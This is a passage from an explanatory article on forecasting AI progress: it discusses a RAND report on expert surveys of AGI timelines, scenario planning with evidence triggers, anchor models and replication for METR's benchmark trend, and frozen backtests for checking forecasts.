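Alternatives such as expert surveys are not obviously better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two large surveys of AI experts taken a year apart. From the first survey to the second, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The second survey's date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

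Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date. Governments could decide beforehand what evidence would change their plans. One suggested trigger is AI completing several-week software projects without human help. In the example, an official could prepare for January 2027 without believing it is the most likely date.

### Making forecasts easier to check

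Costa recommends testing a shared group of models whenever a benchmark changes. These anchor models should come from different developers and range from weak to strong, because testing several similar models would provide little information about the rest of the scale. Open-weight models are useful anchors because anyone who keeps a copy can run it again years later. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer available.

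Independent replication would help show how much the trend depends on METR's methods. A second group could write its own tasks, time its own participants and test the same models. If it found a similar doubling time, the trend would be less likely to result from a peculiarity of METR's tasks. Testing more models on METR's existing tasks can't provide this evidence.

Forecasters can also run frozen backtests, in which they fix their data and method as of a past date and predict results that came later. If someone gives an 80% range for each of ten outcomes, about eight of the results should fall within their ranges. Costa wants these tests to include periods when the benchmark changed, because a method that works on one version may fail when the benchmark is revised.

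Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how reliable its methods are. They call for checks of influential models by organisations other than the AI companies whose futures are at issue. The shortage is worse for capability thresholds, because developers have declared only a handful reached, several of them as a precaution. Backtests can show fairly soon whether a method predicts the next benchmark score, but there are hardly any known crossing dates for testing threshold forecasts.
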